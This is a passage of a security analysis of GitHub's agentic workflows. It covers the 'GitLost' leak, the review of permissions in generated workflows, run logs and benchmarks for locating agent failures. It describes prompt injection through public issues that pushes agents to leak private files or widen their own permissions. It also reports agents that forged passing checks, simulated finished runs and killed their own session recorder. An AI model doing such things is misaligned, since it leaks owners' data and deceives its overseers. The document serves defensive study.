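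Several developers replied on the researchers' own test issue that this was a misconfiguration. Somebody had to create a token, give it access to private repositories and supply it to a workflow that answers public issues. GitHub's documentation already told users to limit access to the repositories they need. One commenter on the discussion site Hacker News compared the test to running an ordinary job that has access to secrets on strangers' code, which people have long known to avoid.

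mcp.directory accepts that the researchers chose the token but points out that a demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates. It considers the more useful question to be how many organizations have a similar token connected to a similar workflow. Nobody seems to have measured this. One token for a whole organization is convenient, so the number is probably not small.

The developers are right about the immediate cause, since the built-in token couldn't have reached the second repository. But this doesn't fully answer Noma's objection. Under GitHub's own threat model, the agent can't be trusted, yet nothing in the run reliably checked whether the comment contained private material. According to mcp.directory, the compiled file limited the agent to adding a comment but didn't restrict what the comment could contain. It is reasonable to expect a system built for untrusted agents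 to catch such a predictable misconfiguration.

In *Under the hood*, GitHub had promised a control of this kind, with rules that would take into account whether information is public or private and the role of the person who wrote it. Integrity filtering covers the writer's role. A rule about public and private information would apply directly to GitLost, because the README was private and the comment was public. The documentation from May doesn't describe such a rule.

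### GitHub's response and later changes

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that Noma had proposed a note in the documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub hadn't added the note when Noma published its findings. GitHub also didn't answer questions from The Register, a technology news site.

GitHub apparently did update the documentation later that month. *GitLost* (Callahan, 2026) reports that GitHub described the vulnerable configuration there but issued no security advisory. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* also mentions an update and adds that Noma regards the design flaw as still present. This is fairly weak evidence, because neither source quotes the new text and Kiteworks promotes its own access controls in the same article. A warning in the documentation also helps only if the authoring agent or its user reads it.

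Two other changes affect the risk, although neither seems to have been a response to GitLost. One is that, since June, workflows no longer generally need a personal access token, so new ones can more easily use just the built-in token. Teams that want an agent to read several private repositories still have to give it wider access.

On 28 July, GitHub began holding potentially malicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Help Net Security reports that the hold doesn't apply to private repositories, where attackers' workflows continued to run. The hold probably wouldn't have stopped Noma's test either, because that test used a legitimate workflow that its owners had installed.

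### Generated or written by hand

It is unknown whether an authoring agent wrote Noma's workflow file, but an agent that followed GitHub's advice could easily have produced its modest settings. Who wrote the file matters less because the permission that made the leak possible belonged to the token. According to the developers who criticized the test, the researchers had created that token themselves.

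Better authoring instructions alone would therefore not have been enough. An authoring agent could have asked whether the repository had any stored tokens and what they could reach, but GitHub's March instructions don't include such a question. The agent could also have set `repos` to the current repository as a precaution, which is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the user's knowledge of the tokens.

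A triage agent loses very little by being restricted to one repository, because the issue, the possible duplicates and CODEOWNERS are usually all there. The restriction is a serious limit for a workflow that answers questions about code spread across several private repositories. Such a workflow could instead post its answers in a private repository, where a maintainer can read them before replying in public. That adds a manual step, but it prevents a stranger from getting a private file just by asking for it.

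## Whether generated configurations are reviewed

Many excess permissions are easy to see, unlike the reach of the stored token in Noma's test. `read-all` is one line near the top of a file, and a maintainer who knows which permissions triage needs could replace it in a minute, but only if someone reads that line and questions it.

It is unclear how often people review generated configurations. The closest studies cover hand-written workflows, the permission prompts people answer while an agent is running, and language models that audit workflow files. None of them gave reviewers a generated agent workflow with a known excess permission and counted how many noticed it. They show how people and models handle similar decisions, but they can't provide a detection rate for agentic authoring or show whether generated permissions get more or less scrutiny than hand-written ones.

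### What the reviewer sees

If the triage request comes in through GitHub's form, the reviewer gets a pull request with a short workflow file, a much longer lock file and a description. Under GitHub's March 2026 instructions, the description must explain the workflow, link to the form and mention that people can edit the prompt without recompiling. The agent could add a reason for each permission, but the instructions for the description don't include this.

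A user who works with the agent in a conversation gets even less. When the agent finishes, it tells the user that the workflow compiled and that committing and pushing it will activate it. GitHub also instructs the agent not to end with a verbose summary.

In its current guide to creating workflows, GitHub doesn't ask for an explanation of permissions either. It estimates that the whole job takes 5 to 15 minutes, and notes that only some coding agents open a pull request. GitHub recommends a review before the agent commits the files, but the reviewer is the person who asked for the workflow, who probably wants to see it run.

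The workflow file is easy to read partly because it leaves out the defaults, including the open shell. The current format still allows defaults to be left out. For example, a file without an `engine` line runs on Copilot.

The lock file is more complete than the Markdown file. It contains the permissions, the imported components and the protections that the compiler adds, and GitHub recommends inspecting it to see exactly what will run. If somebody narrows the permissions in the Markdown file but forgets to recompile, the workflow keeps running with the old ones. The compiler computes a hash of the frontmatter, so a program can detect the mismatch, but a person who reads only the Markdown file can't.

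The best place to start a review is the top of the lock file, where, according to GitHub's *Workflow Structure*, a header lists every secret the workflow refers to and every outside component it uses. The example there has two secrets, the Copilot token and the built-in GitHub token. A third secret with an unfamiliar name would be worth asking about. The token in Noma's test would presumably have appeared in this list, but a reviewer couldn't have learned from its name which repositories it covered.

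Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating outdated components, opens pull requests that change GitHub's own components in the lock file. GitHub tells users not to merge these because the compiler manages those versions. A reviewer who routinely approves Dependabot's updates could easily approve these too.

### Changes to the prompt after review

The prompt can change after somebody has approved the workflow. GitHub's *Editing Workflows* confirms that GitHub Actions still loads the prompt at run time, as it did in March, so an edit takes effect on the next run without recompiling. Changes to the frontmatter require recompiling. GitHub presents this as a way to improve the instructions quickly while keeping strict control over security settings.

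That is partly reasonable, since a new prompt can't give the workflow a new permission. But the prompt determines which permissions the task needs and what the agent does with them. If the team deletes the step that looks up owners in CODEOWNERS, `contents: read` becomes unnecessary even though the permission list hasn't changed.

Editing the prompt can also make an existing excess permission dangerous. Suppose the triage workflow has `read-all`, and a maintainer adds "mention any known vulnerability that might explain the bug" to its prompt. The agent could then publish an unpatched vulnerability in a comment. Whoever approved `read-all` months earlier did so when the prompt had nothing to do with vulnerabilities.

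Editing the prompt still changes a file in the repository, so a team that requires review for every change will see the edit. But they will see only one sentence of English, with nothing to suggest that it affects security. Teams that want a stronger check can turn on `inlined-imports`. According to GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*, the hash then covers the prompt as well, and any edit to the prompt invalidates the hash.

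### Permissions in hand-written workflows

People were careless about permissions long before agents wrote workflows. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged, meaning that they could write to the repository when read access should have been the norm.

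The figure reflects GitHub's default at the time more than anybody's judgment. Only 900 of the workflows set the `permissions` field, and the rest got the default, which included write access. Of those 900, 62% chose read-only access, so the few people who thought about permissions often made a cautious choice.

The 99.8% also isn't the share of workflows with an excess permission in the strict sense of G − N, because Koishybayev and colleagues didn't establish which permissions each workflow needed. They collected only repositories whose workflows changed something on GitHub or used its programming interface, so some of those workflows must have needed a write permission for part of their work. The lower figure of 46.3% from Moazen and colleagues isn't evidence that workflow authors have improved, because it uses a different definition.

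The lesson for agentic authoring is that most people keep the default permissions. The read-only default in GitHub Agentic Workflows makes this habit less harmful, but doesn't make people more likely to notice `read-all`.

Telling people about a problem may not be enough either. Koishybayev and colleagues found 333 repositories that seemed to have a password or other secret written directly in a workflow file, and they notified all the maintainers. Only 11 confirmed the leak and fixed it. Most never replied, and a few said they had exposed the secret on purpose because a tool required it. Some of the silent projects may have been inactive, but these were specific warnings about a serious problem, and a permission that merely looks too broad is much less alarming.

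Automation has worked better than advice for identifying third-party components by hash. GitHub recommended using hashes, but only about 1% of the 601,338 references in the study used one. The compiler for agentic workflows now adds them automatically.

### The audit of 95 workflows

In a more recent study, *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026) had language models check 95 workflows from Java projects against 30 good-practice criteria from GitHub's documentation. They excluded small and inactive projects by requiring at least 10 stars and 50 workflow runs. Four models checked each workflow, GPT-5 helped settle disagreements, and people reviewed some of the cases that remained.

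Workflows initially met 28% of the criteria, which is the headline figure. This rose to 37% after GPT-5's decisions and to 38% after the human review. A single criterion concerned permissions, and only four of the 95 workflows (about 4%) met it.

These percentages are less solid than they look:

- A criterion counts as met only if enough of the reviewers agree about it. If the models remain split, the workflow fails. The models disagreed more about permissions than about any other part of the file, so some of the 91 failures may reflect confusion among the models.
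- The overall figures use all 2,850 checks as the denominator, although 43% of the evaluations were "not applicable". Workflows therefore look worse than they would if the study had counted only the criteria that applied to them.
- The counts credit all 95 workflows with handling failures properly and notifying somebody. The manual review found several that lacked notifications, so agreement among the models seems to have passed for compliance in some cases.

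Abrokwah and Ghaleb also seem to have made an arithmetic mistake. They conclude that fewer than 10% of workflows follow even the most common practices, but they found 88 compliant checks for clear job names across 95 workflows, which is 93%. The 8% they report is the share of all compliant checks that concern job names.

If the counts are roughly right, the corrected figure sharpens the contrast with permissions. Authors nearly always gave their jobs clear names, which help people read the file, but hardly ever limited permissions, which have no visible effect on a normal run. The exact 4% isn't worth relying on, but it is consistent with the 2022 study, which used very different methods.

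Neither study observed anyone reviewing a workflow, so a poor permission list could mean that nobody looked at it, or that somebody looked and saw no problem. More reviewers would help in the first case, but in the second, reviewers would need better information.

### How people answer permission prompts

Parkinson and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. They argue that people tend to approve broad increases in access so that they can get on with their work.

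The 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If 20 of 1,000 prompts were unsafe, users who approved 930 could have refused all 20 along with 50 harmless ones, or approved all 20 and refused 70 harmless ones for other reasons. Judging how well they reviewed the prompts would require knowing how many unsafe ones they approved. Still, people who approve more than nine in ten requests may start to do so out of habit.

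*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. It found that the commercial agents tend either to ask the user so often that the prompts become a burden, or to let a model decide and give the user little insight into how.

ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode controls a remote browser but offered no permission settings for it. Agent mode opened Gmail without asking, although the same action required permission in chat mode.

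Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but with it on, Claude created an email draft without asking. A record in the browser showed that the system had marked the action as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Codex's automatic reviewer was disclosed more clearly and was off by default, but turning it on applied it to every tool in the session.

The research prototypes have different weaknesses. Michael and Roesner checked 21 systems for three qualities: little work for the user, a formal definition of what the policy allows, and enforcement by fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. None had all three. Five predict the policy from the user's request or other context instead of asking the user for one, much as an authoring agent does when it writes a permission list.

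The survey compares designs and doesn't test how well people use them, so it can't show how many bad permissions people approve. It does help explain why reviewing a workflow file might work better than answering prompts. The reviewer can see the whole permission list at once, take as long as necessary and ask a colleague. Anyone with write access can also change the list later, whereas only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. The researchers couldn't find a way to permanently withdraw access to a folder from within the Claude Cowork app.

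The damage from a bad answer in a chat may stop when the session ends, but an approval in a repository lasts much longer.

### Reviewing every run

A team that doesn't trust its review of the configuration can review the results instead. GitHub lets authors add an approval step before a workflow's safe outputs take effect. The run pauses after threat detection until a named reviewer approves it. GitHub's infrastructure enforces the pause, so the agent can't bypass it.

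For triage, the reviewer could read each comment before it appeared and might catch a private file in a public comment, which the automated protections failed to stop in Noma's test. This would be a lot of work for a busy project, because every new issue would need an approval. Nearly all of the comments would be harmless, so the reviewer could soon be approving them without reading. An approval step makes more sense for a weekly workflow, such as one that publishes release notes, where somebody has time to read the one result.

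Generated workflows can also create more work for reviewers. Three of the five sample requests in GitHub's guide ask for workflows that open pull requests: one updates the documentation daily, another maintains a file of instructions for coding agents weekly, and a third regularly looks for small maintenance jobs. The documentation workflow alone could produce seven pull requests a week. The maintainers who review these would have less time to review a pull request that adds a permission to the triage workflow.

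### Asking other models to review

The audit of the 95 workflows provides some evidence, mostly discouraging, on whether models could review permissions when people lack the attention to do so. Abrokwah and Ghaleb asked four small open models to act as expert auditors. Each model received the workflow file and the checklist, and answered each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable". All four agreed on 27% of the checks, three agreed on another 39%, and they were more evenly split on the remaining 35%.

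Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several reviewers, corrects for this:

`κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)`

P is how often two reviewers agree on average, and Pₑ is how often they would agree if they gave the same mix of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For example, two reviewers who each say yes half the time would agree on 50% of questions by chance. If they agree on 64%, kappa is (0.64 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.28.

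The four models also had a kappa of 0.28. They chose from three answers, so the chance level was different than in the example. The published counts imply that two models picked at random agreed on between 52% and 58% of the checks.

The models agreed on permissions only 33% of the time, compared with 74% for settings that apply to the whole workflow. A team could have a person review the cases where the models disagree, which is roughly what Abrokwah and Ghaleb recommend. At these rates, that person would still have to review about two-thirds of the permission checks.

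Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. The study compares the models' answers with 295 that people had validated:

| Model | Agreement rate | Accuracy on validated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 25% |
| Phi-4 14B | 71% | 49% |
| Mistral-0.3 7B | 70% | 36% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 61% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | n/a | 48% |

Gemma had the highest agreement rate but was right only a quarter of the time. The validated answers apparently came from disputed cases, so the models would probably have scored better on a random sample. Even so, GPT-5 did no better than Phi-4, a much smaller model. When GPT-5 answered "yes", which for most criteria means the workflow complies, it was right 17% of the time. A reviewer that wrongly reports that everything is fine can be worse than no reviewer, because people stop checking for problems.

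Abrokwah and Ghaleb are more positive about GPT-5. They report that it agreed with experts in 87% of the 79 disputed cases that people reviewed, but they don't explain how this fits with an accuracy of 48%. They also credit it with reducing the manual work by 81%. GPT-5 settled 564 of the 988 disputes, leaving 424. The 81% reduction comes from reviewing only 79 of those 424 by hand and leaving out the other 345, which any team could do without GPT-5.

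The models made understandable mistakes. For example, they often treated every workflow as needing a security scan, or required a hash for a component stored in the same repository, where a hash isn't possible. They were given only the workflow file, and many of the questions depend on what the workflow is for.

A model reviewing generated workflows could do better if it also had the original request. It could then flag permissions the task doesn't seem to need, such as access to vulnerability alerts in an issue-triage workflow. Current models are also much stronger than the ones in this study, so 0.28 is a poor predictor of their performance. That result is still a good reason to test a model reviewer on workflows with known problems before relying on it.

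A reviewing model that follows the same instructions as the authoring agent may well approve `read-all`, because those instructions present it as the correct starting point. Separate instructions would avoid this, for example by requiring the reviewer to connect each permission to a step in the prompt. The reviewer is also exposed to prompt injection if somebody copies a workflow from another repository, since the workflow's author could have included text aimed at the reviewer. Parkinson and colleagues point to research in which attackers subverted models meant to monitor other agents.

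### Scanners and summaries of changes

A rule-based scanner gives the same result every time it checks the same file, and text from a stranger can't make it ignore a rule. Its usefulness depends on its rules. Abrokwah and Ghaleb note that the common checkers actionlint and yamllint look for problems such as malformed files and invalid references. A workflow that grants write access to everything can pass these checks, because `write-all` is a valid setting. The compiler for agentic workflows is stricter about write access, but it accepts `read-all`.

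A team could add its own rule against `read-all` in a few minutes, which would catch the most obvious case. A rule that decides whether a particular workflow needs `pull-requests: read` would be harder to write. For triage, that depends on how the agent finds the right assignee, which only the prompt describes.

Another option is to give the human reviewer a short summary of what changed. If an agent replaced the triage workflow's two permissions with `read-all`, the summary might be: "This workflow can now read 13 more kinds of data, including vulnerability alerts. Anyone with a GitHub account can start it, and it posts public comments." A maintainer who would have approved `read-all` without much thought might question the change after reading this summary.

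A program should write the facts in this summary by comparing the old and new lock files. Parkinson and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent asks for more access during a run, the explanation should come from trusted records, because an attacker who has misled the agent also controls what it tells the owner. Even an honest authoring agent may be a bad source. If it added a permission because it misunderstood the task, its explanation will contain the same misunderstanding.

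The three methods would probably catch different problems in the triage workflow:

| Problem | Rule-based scanner | Model with the original request | Summary for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write permission | Yes, strict mode rejects it | Probably | Yes |
| `read-all` | Only with a custom rule | Perhaps, depending on its instructions | Yes, if the person knows what triage needs |
| Stored token with broad access | Can flag the secret, but not what it reaches | Can ask about it | Can name it, but somebody has to look up its access |
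| Permission left over after a prompt edit | No | Perhaps | No, because the permissions haven't changed |

These judgments are based on how each method works, not on test results. They suggest running the scanner on every change, since it is consistent and takes few resources, and using the model and the person only for questions that depend on the task. All three have trouble with the broad token because its permissions aren't recorded in the repository, so somebody has to check the token's own settings.

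Parkinson and colleagues propose user studies in which some owners receive individual prompts and others receive grouped requests with explanations. The studies would measure how often owners approve malicious requests and how long they take to decide. Researchers could test the review of generated workflows in a similar way, by adding an unneeded permission to half of a set of pull requests, giving some reviewers only the files and others a summary as well, and counting how many reviewers find the permission. They would also have to count the necessary permissions that reviewers remove by mistake, since a reviewer who rejected every permission would otherwise get a perfect score.

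## How agents use run logs to debug workflows

The triage workflow's run logs may show a permission that a reviewer missed before it went live, but usually nobody opens the logs until a run has failed. An agent reading them at that point will find plenty of evidence of missing permissions but very little of unnecessary ones.

### What a run records

GitHub logs activity at each boundary between the running agent and the systems around it. GitHub describes four logging points:

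| Logging point | What it records |
|---|---|
| Firewall | Network activity and its destinations |
| Model proxy | Details of requests to the model and its responses |
| MCP gateway and servers | Tool calls |
| Agent container | Potentially sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables |

When the triage agent searches for duplicates, for example, the proxy records the exchange containing the model's search request, and the gateway records the search itself. GitHub's *Debugging Workflows* also lists files that people can download after a run, including the full prompt, the agent's raw input and output, and the writes it requested.

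None of the four logs lists the permissions a run used. The firewall log has one line per connection, with an address such as `api.github.com:443`, so reading an issue looks the same there as reading a vulnerability alert. The gateway's record of tool calls is more useful, but somebody has to work out which permission each call needs. A workflow that uses `gh-proxy` doesn't start a GitHub MCP server, so its GitHub activity presumably appears only as shell commands in the agent's log.

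The command `gh aw audit` combines these records into one report. GitHub's *Auditing Workflows* lists 30 possible sections for the report, including missing tools, missing data, firewall activity and the items a run created. None of the section names refers to unused permissions.

### From a failed run to a pull request

GitHub recommends starting with Copilot's command-line program. The user pastes in the URL of the failed run, and Copilot downloads the logs, looks for the cause and suggests a fix or opens a pull request. Other coding agents can do the same job with a standalone instruction file.

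An older copy of the debugging prompt gives the steps in more detail. GitHub tells the debugging agent to take the run's number from the URL, audit the run and check which tools the workflow's agent tried to call but couldn't. The debugging agent compares the attempted writes with the safe outputs in the workflow file, and reads the raw log to find out why the workflow's agent chose a particular tool. It then recommends an exact change and compiles the workflow.

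Three common causes leave fairly clear traces:

| Cause | Typical trace | Documented repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | "Tool not found", or an entry in `missing_tools` | Correct the name, declare the tool or enable the safe output |
| Permission error | HTTP 403, or "Resource not accessible" | Change the permission list or the token |
| Blocked network | `DENIED CONNECT` and an address | Add the domain to the allowed list |

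When a tool is reported missing, the agent may only have called it by the wrong name. In GitHub's example, the running agent called `safeoutputs-create_pull_request`, but the tool's name was `create_pull_request`. Correcting the prompt fixes this without giving the workflow any new access. A debugging agent that looked only at the error message might declare another tool instead.

The debugging agent can also start a new run and audit it when it finishes. This works well for a daily report. A triage workflow is harder to test this way because a manually started run has no new issue to read unless the author has added a way to supply one.

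In its older prompt, GitHub tells the agent to suggest a strict compile only if the workflow is ready for production. The authoring instructions from March 2026 require strict mode from the start. An agent following the older prompt could therefore have repaired a workflow under weaker checks than the workflow had originally passed, although GitHub now describes strict security as the default.

### What a running agent notices about its own mistakes

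The running agent can report a missing tool, missing data or incomplete work through diagnostic outputs that GitHub provides.

These reports depend on the agent noticing the problem. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never acknowledged its first mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

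Feedback from the environment strongly affected whether agents solved their tasks. Software agents missed their own mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of those tasks. A triage agent gets helpful feedback when GitHub rejects a label, but none when it assigns an issue to the wrong person.

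The model that ran the workflow can also debug it by reading the log afterwards, when it knows how the run ended. But it may misread an ambiguous instruction the same way twice, and the running agent's explanation of its actions may lead the debugging agent to repeat the original mistake. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. A debugging agent should therefore give more weight to the recorded tool calls and GitHub's responses than to the running agent's explanation of them.

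Even a log without errors can be misleading. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

### Agents that audit other agents' runs

A separate auditing agent has its own prompt and can look at many runs at once, including runs that nobody has complained about. GitHub uses several in its own project. Its *Agent Factory* lists a general audit agent, a failure investigator that runs every six hours, and a "Daily AgentRx Trace Optimizer", whose name refers to a research method for finding mistakes in logs.

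The failure investigator scans the repository's workflow runs and files an issue when it finds a cause. In June 2026 it reported that a daily workflow had failed six days in a row because of a timeout. It also found that another workflow failed every time it reached a limit of 50 model calls, a problem no existing issue covered. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) reports that the investigator used over 4.7 million tokens across three runs that week. A six-hour schedule would normally produce 28 runs a week, and GitHub doesn't explain the difference. A frequent schedule also doesn't guarantee early detection, since the daily workflow had been failing for nearly a week before this report.

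CI Doctor, another of these agents, investigates failed builds and tests. According to GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), maintainers merged 9 of the 13 pull requests it led to (69%). That is encouraging, but the examples involve retrying failed downloads and similar build problems. They show that an agent can turn a log into an acceptable fix, but they don't show whether it can choose the narrowest permission.

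A later post in GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* series describes the general audit agent, which had produced 93 audit reports and nine issues, four of which led to pull requests by other agents. The reports need checking. For example, GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Audit Report* (2025) says it covers the last 24 hours but dates the period 13 to 15 November. It covers 98 runs of 30 workflows and gives a success rate of 80.6% among completed runs.

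Auditing agents can compare runs as well as count failures. `gh aw logs` groups recent runs by outcome, type of task, style of execution and use of resources. It gives a high-severity warning if failed runs use at least three times as many tokens as successful ones, or if every run in a group failed. The documentation gives no minimum group size, so a single failed run of an unusual kind might trigger the warning.

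Another check compares a run with an earlier one. GitHub describes a warning about a run that took 16 turns when the earlier run had succeeded with none. The warning is a reasonable cause to check the log, but a run with no turns presumably never called the model, so it is a poor baseline for a run that had work to do.

### The access that auditing agents get

GitHub's documentation has four sample workflows that read audit results, and all four grant write permission directly. The one that posts findings on a pull request has `pull-requests: write`, the two that file issues have `issues: write`, and the weekly digest has `discussions: write`. None has a `safe-outputs` block. This goes against GitHub's own advice, and strict mode bans write permissions, so an authoring agent that copied one of these samples would have to fix it before it would compile.

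CI Doctor's settings restrict writing more tightly. In a copy of *CI Failure Doctor*, it can create issues and add comments only through safe outputs. But it also has `read-all` permissions and tools for searching and fetching web pages. Since the logs it reads may contain a stranger's text, it has the combination of access that Parkinson and colleagues would forbid.

The trigger can be a problem too. GitHub's *Zizmor Security Analysis Report* (2025), which covers a security scan of 67 agentic workflows, found three high-severity problems, one in CI Doctor and two in similar monitoring workflows. All three workflows start when another workflow finishes, and GitHub then gives them the permissions of the default branch rather than those of the event that started the first workflow. An outsider's pull request could therefore start a run with more access than the outsider's own workflow had.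 One suggested fix is to run the monitor on a schedule instead.

### Untrusted text and gaps in the logs

A log contains much of what the running agent read. If a stranger hides an instruction in an issue, the triage agent reads it first, and the debugging agent may read it later in the saved prompt. Unlike the triage agent, the debugging agent can edit the workflow. For example, an attacker could file an issue that makes triage fail and says "the fix for this error is to add `issues: write`". A debugging agent might mistake that for advice from the project.

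GitHub warns that a misled agent with a shell can search workflow logs for credentials. Redaction may miss some credentials, so access to the logs also needs to be limited. GitHub's *GH-AW as an MCP Server* describes an option that restricts the log and audit tools to users with write access or higher. The option is off unless the person who starts the server turns it on.

The record may also have gaps:

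- A run that somebody cancelled may have no file of requested writes. GitHub recommends running it again instead of looking for the file.
- The report on an older run may lack data about token use.
- Once the agent has requested a write, a watchdog can stop a process that goes quiet, even if it is still doing useful work. The log then ends before the work does.
- An agent can interfere with the recording. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

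In June, GitHub began adding the last five tool calls to the issue that reports a denied tool. These calls should be enough to show what the agent was trying to do, but they may not show why. Software runs in Rahman and colleagues' study averaged 28 steps, so the original mistake could have come much earlier.

### How accurately models find mistakes

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. A model has to name the agent responsible and the step that caused the failure. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

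The difference comes partly from the measures. If *e* is the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure and *ê* is the model's guess, step accuracy is

`P(ê = e)`

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy only requires the same agent to have taken both steps. The triage workflow has only one agent, so naming it doesn't help, and the step score is more relevant here.

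TRAIL, also from 2025, uses 148 logs from a research system with several agents and from a single coding agent. People marked 841 errors in the logs and sorted them into more than 20 categories, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). TRAIL's strictest score requires a model to identify both an error's location and its category. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) reported in *TRAIL* that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11%.

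#### Better methods and easier tests

Newer methods do better on Who&When. *FALAT* (2026) searches a log by following the dependencies between steps. It found the exact step in 46.0% of the benchmark's algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of its hand-crafted ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 without this method. When guesses within five steps counted as correct, FALAT scored 53.4% on the hand-crafted runs, and a guess that close would at least show a person where to start reading.

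*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, in which a model first writes rules that a correct run should satisfy. For triage, a rule might be that each issue gets exactly one type label. AgentRx then checks every step against the rules and gives the results to another model, which decides where the run went wrong. *AgentAtlas* (2026) reports that AgentRx improved on a prompting baseline by 23.6 percentage points.

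On some tests, a high score requires little understanding of the log. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), 68.1% of first errors were in the first tool call, so always choosing that call would score 68.1%. Models that understand the log can also score low. *AgentAtlas* suggests that some models lose points because they choose the step where an error became visible, while the answer key lists the decision that caused it.

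Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs, many more than the original benchmark. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's creators added one error to each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so the error behind each failure is known. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because performance on them is "nearly saturated". But an error added to an otherwise good run may well stand out, so high scores on these runs don't show that models can diagnose naturally occurring failures equally well.

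#### Failures that occurred naturally

Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, Traverse, has 1,423 real runs in which people marked the first mistake. First mistakes occur throughout the runs, so a model can't do well by always guessing the same position. Rahman and colleagues tested how accurately six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could find the first mistake. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer.

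Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on such labels, and it located mistakes better than the six larger models. Using Scout to choose among an agent's attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%. A specialized model might therefore read logs better than the general model that runs the workflow.

Many failures have no single cause. In Rahman and colleagues' study, about 43% of failed runs had no turning point, and the problems built up gradually. People also find long logs difficult. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that three annotators marked the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps but 0.67 for coding runs that averaged 120.

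Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether the steps that models blame are really the causes. They restarted agents from intermediate points in failed runs and estimated

`V(hₜ)`

the probability of success from step *t* onwards. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten restarts before a certain step and one of ten after it. That step is probably where the run was lost. If the success rate is the same before and after, changing the step is unlikely to help.

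The tests used 150 software tasks, with two open models as agents and four frontier models as judges. The probability of success didn't drop at 66% of the steps the judges blamed. Only 7 of 188 answers, under 4%, named the decisive step. The newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. The samples of successful runs are tiny, but a judge that finds a mistake in nearly every log will propose many unnecessary repairs.

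These benchmarks mostly cover an agent's decisions rather than faults in a workflow's configuration. Faults such as an HTTP 403 or a blocked domain are much easier to find, and an ordinary program can search for them. The low scores are more relevant to complaints such as "it keeps assigning issues to the wrong people". None of the benchmarks measures whether the resulting change to a permission list is too broad.

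### Two ways to repair a missing label

Suppose the authoring agent forgot `add-labels` in the triage workflow, so it can't label anything. A debugging agent could repair it by giving the running agent write access to issues:

```
# Broad repair, with strict mode off
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
```

Or it could declare the missing write as a safe output:

```
# Narrow repair
permissions:
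  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:      # new
  add-comment:
  assign-to-user:
```

If the running agent's tools pass its writes through, both repairs put the right label on the next issue, and the error disappears from the log:

| | Broad repair | Narrow repair |
|---|---|---|
| The label appears | Yes | Yes |
| The agent could also edit or close issues | Yes | No |
| Limit on labeling per run | None in the workflow file | 5 calls |
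| Threat detection before the label appears | No | Yes |

The debugging agent's choice of repair could depend on how the error is worded. If the running agent reported a missing tool, the log would suggest `add-labels` as the repair. If the running agent instead tried to add the label with a shell command, GitHub would reject the request with a 403, which looks like a missing permission.

GitHub's *Workflow Health Monitoring Runbook*, a repair guide, could lead an agent to the broad repair. A fork's copy links 403 errors to missing permissions and lists `issues: write` as the permission for creating or updating issues. Its complete triage example includes that permission and a safe output for creating issues, but not `add-labels`, even though the prompt asks the agent to determine labels. GitHub's *Add workflow health monitoring runbook* (2025) shows that Copilot wrote the original guide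 and a maintainer merged it, so mistakes in such a guide can pass from one agent to another.

A reviewer can tell the two repairs apart in the pull request by checking whether the `permissions` block changed. The audit report's summary of safe outputs should include label requests only if the repair was the narrow one.

### Whether repeated repair widens access

Repeated repair probably tends to widen a workflow's access. Repairs start with errors, and excess permissions don't cause any, so agents have many reasons to add access and almost none to remove it. This is an inference, because no study appears to have counted the permissions of a set of generated workflows over many repairs.

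GitHub's instructions fit this pattern. The older debugging prompt lists eight kinds of problem, including insufficient permissions, missing tools and blocked domains, but not excess access. The three repairs in the runbook's case study add a read permission, a GitHub toolset and a set of inputs. All three may have been necessary, and three repairs in a guide to fixing failures can't establish a trend.

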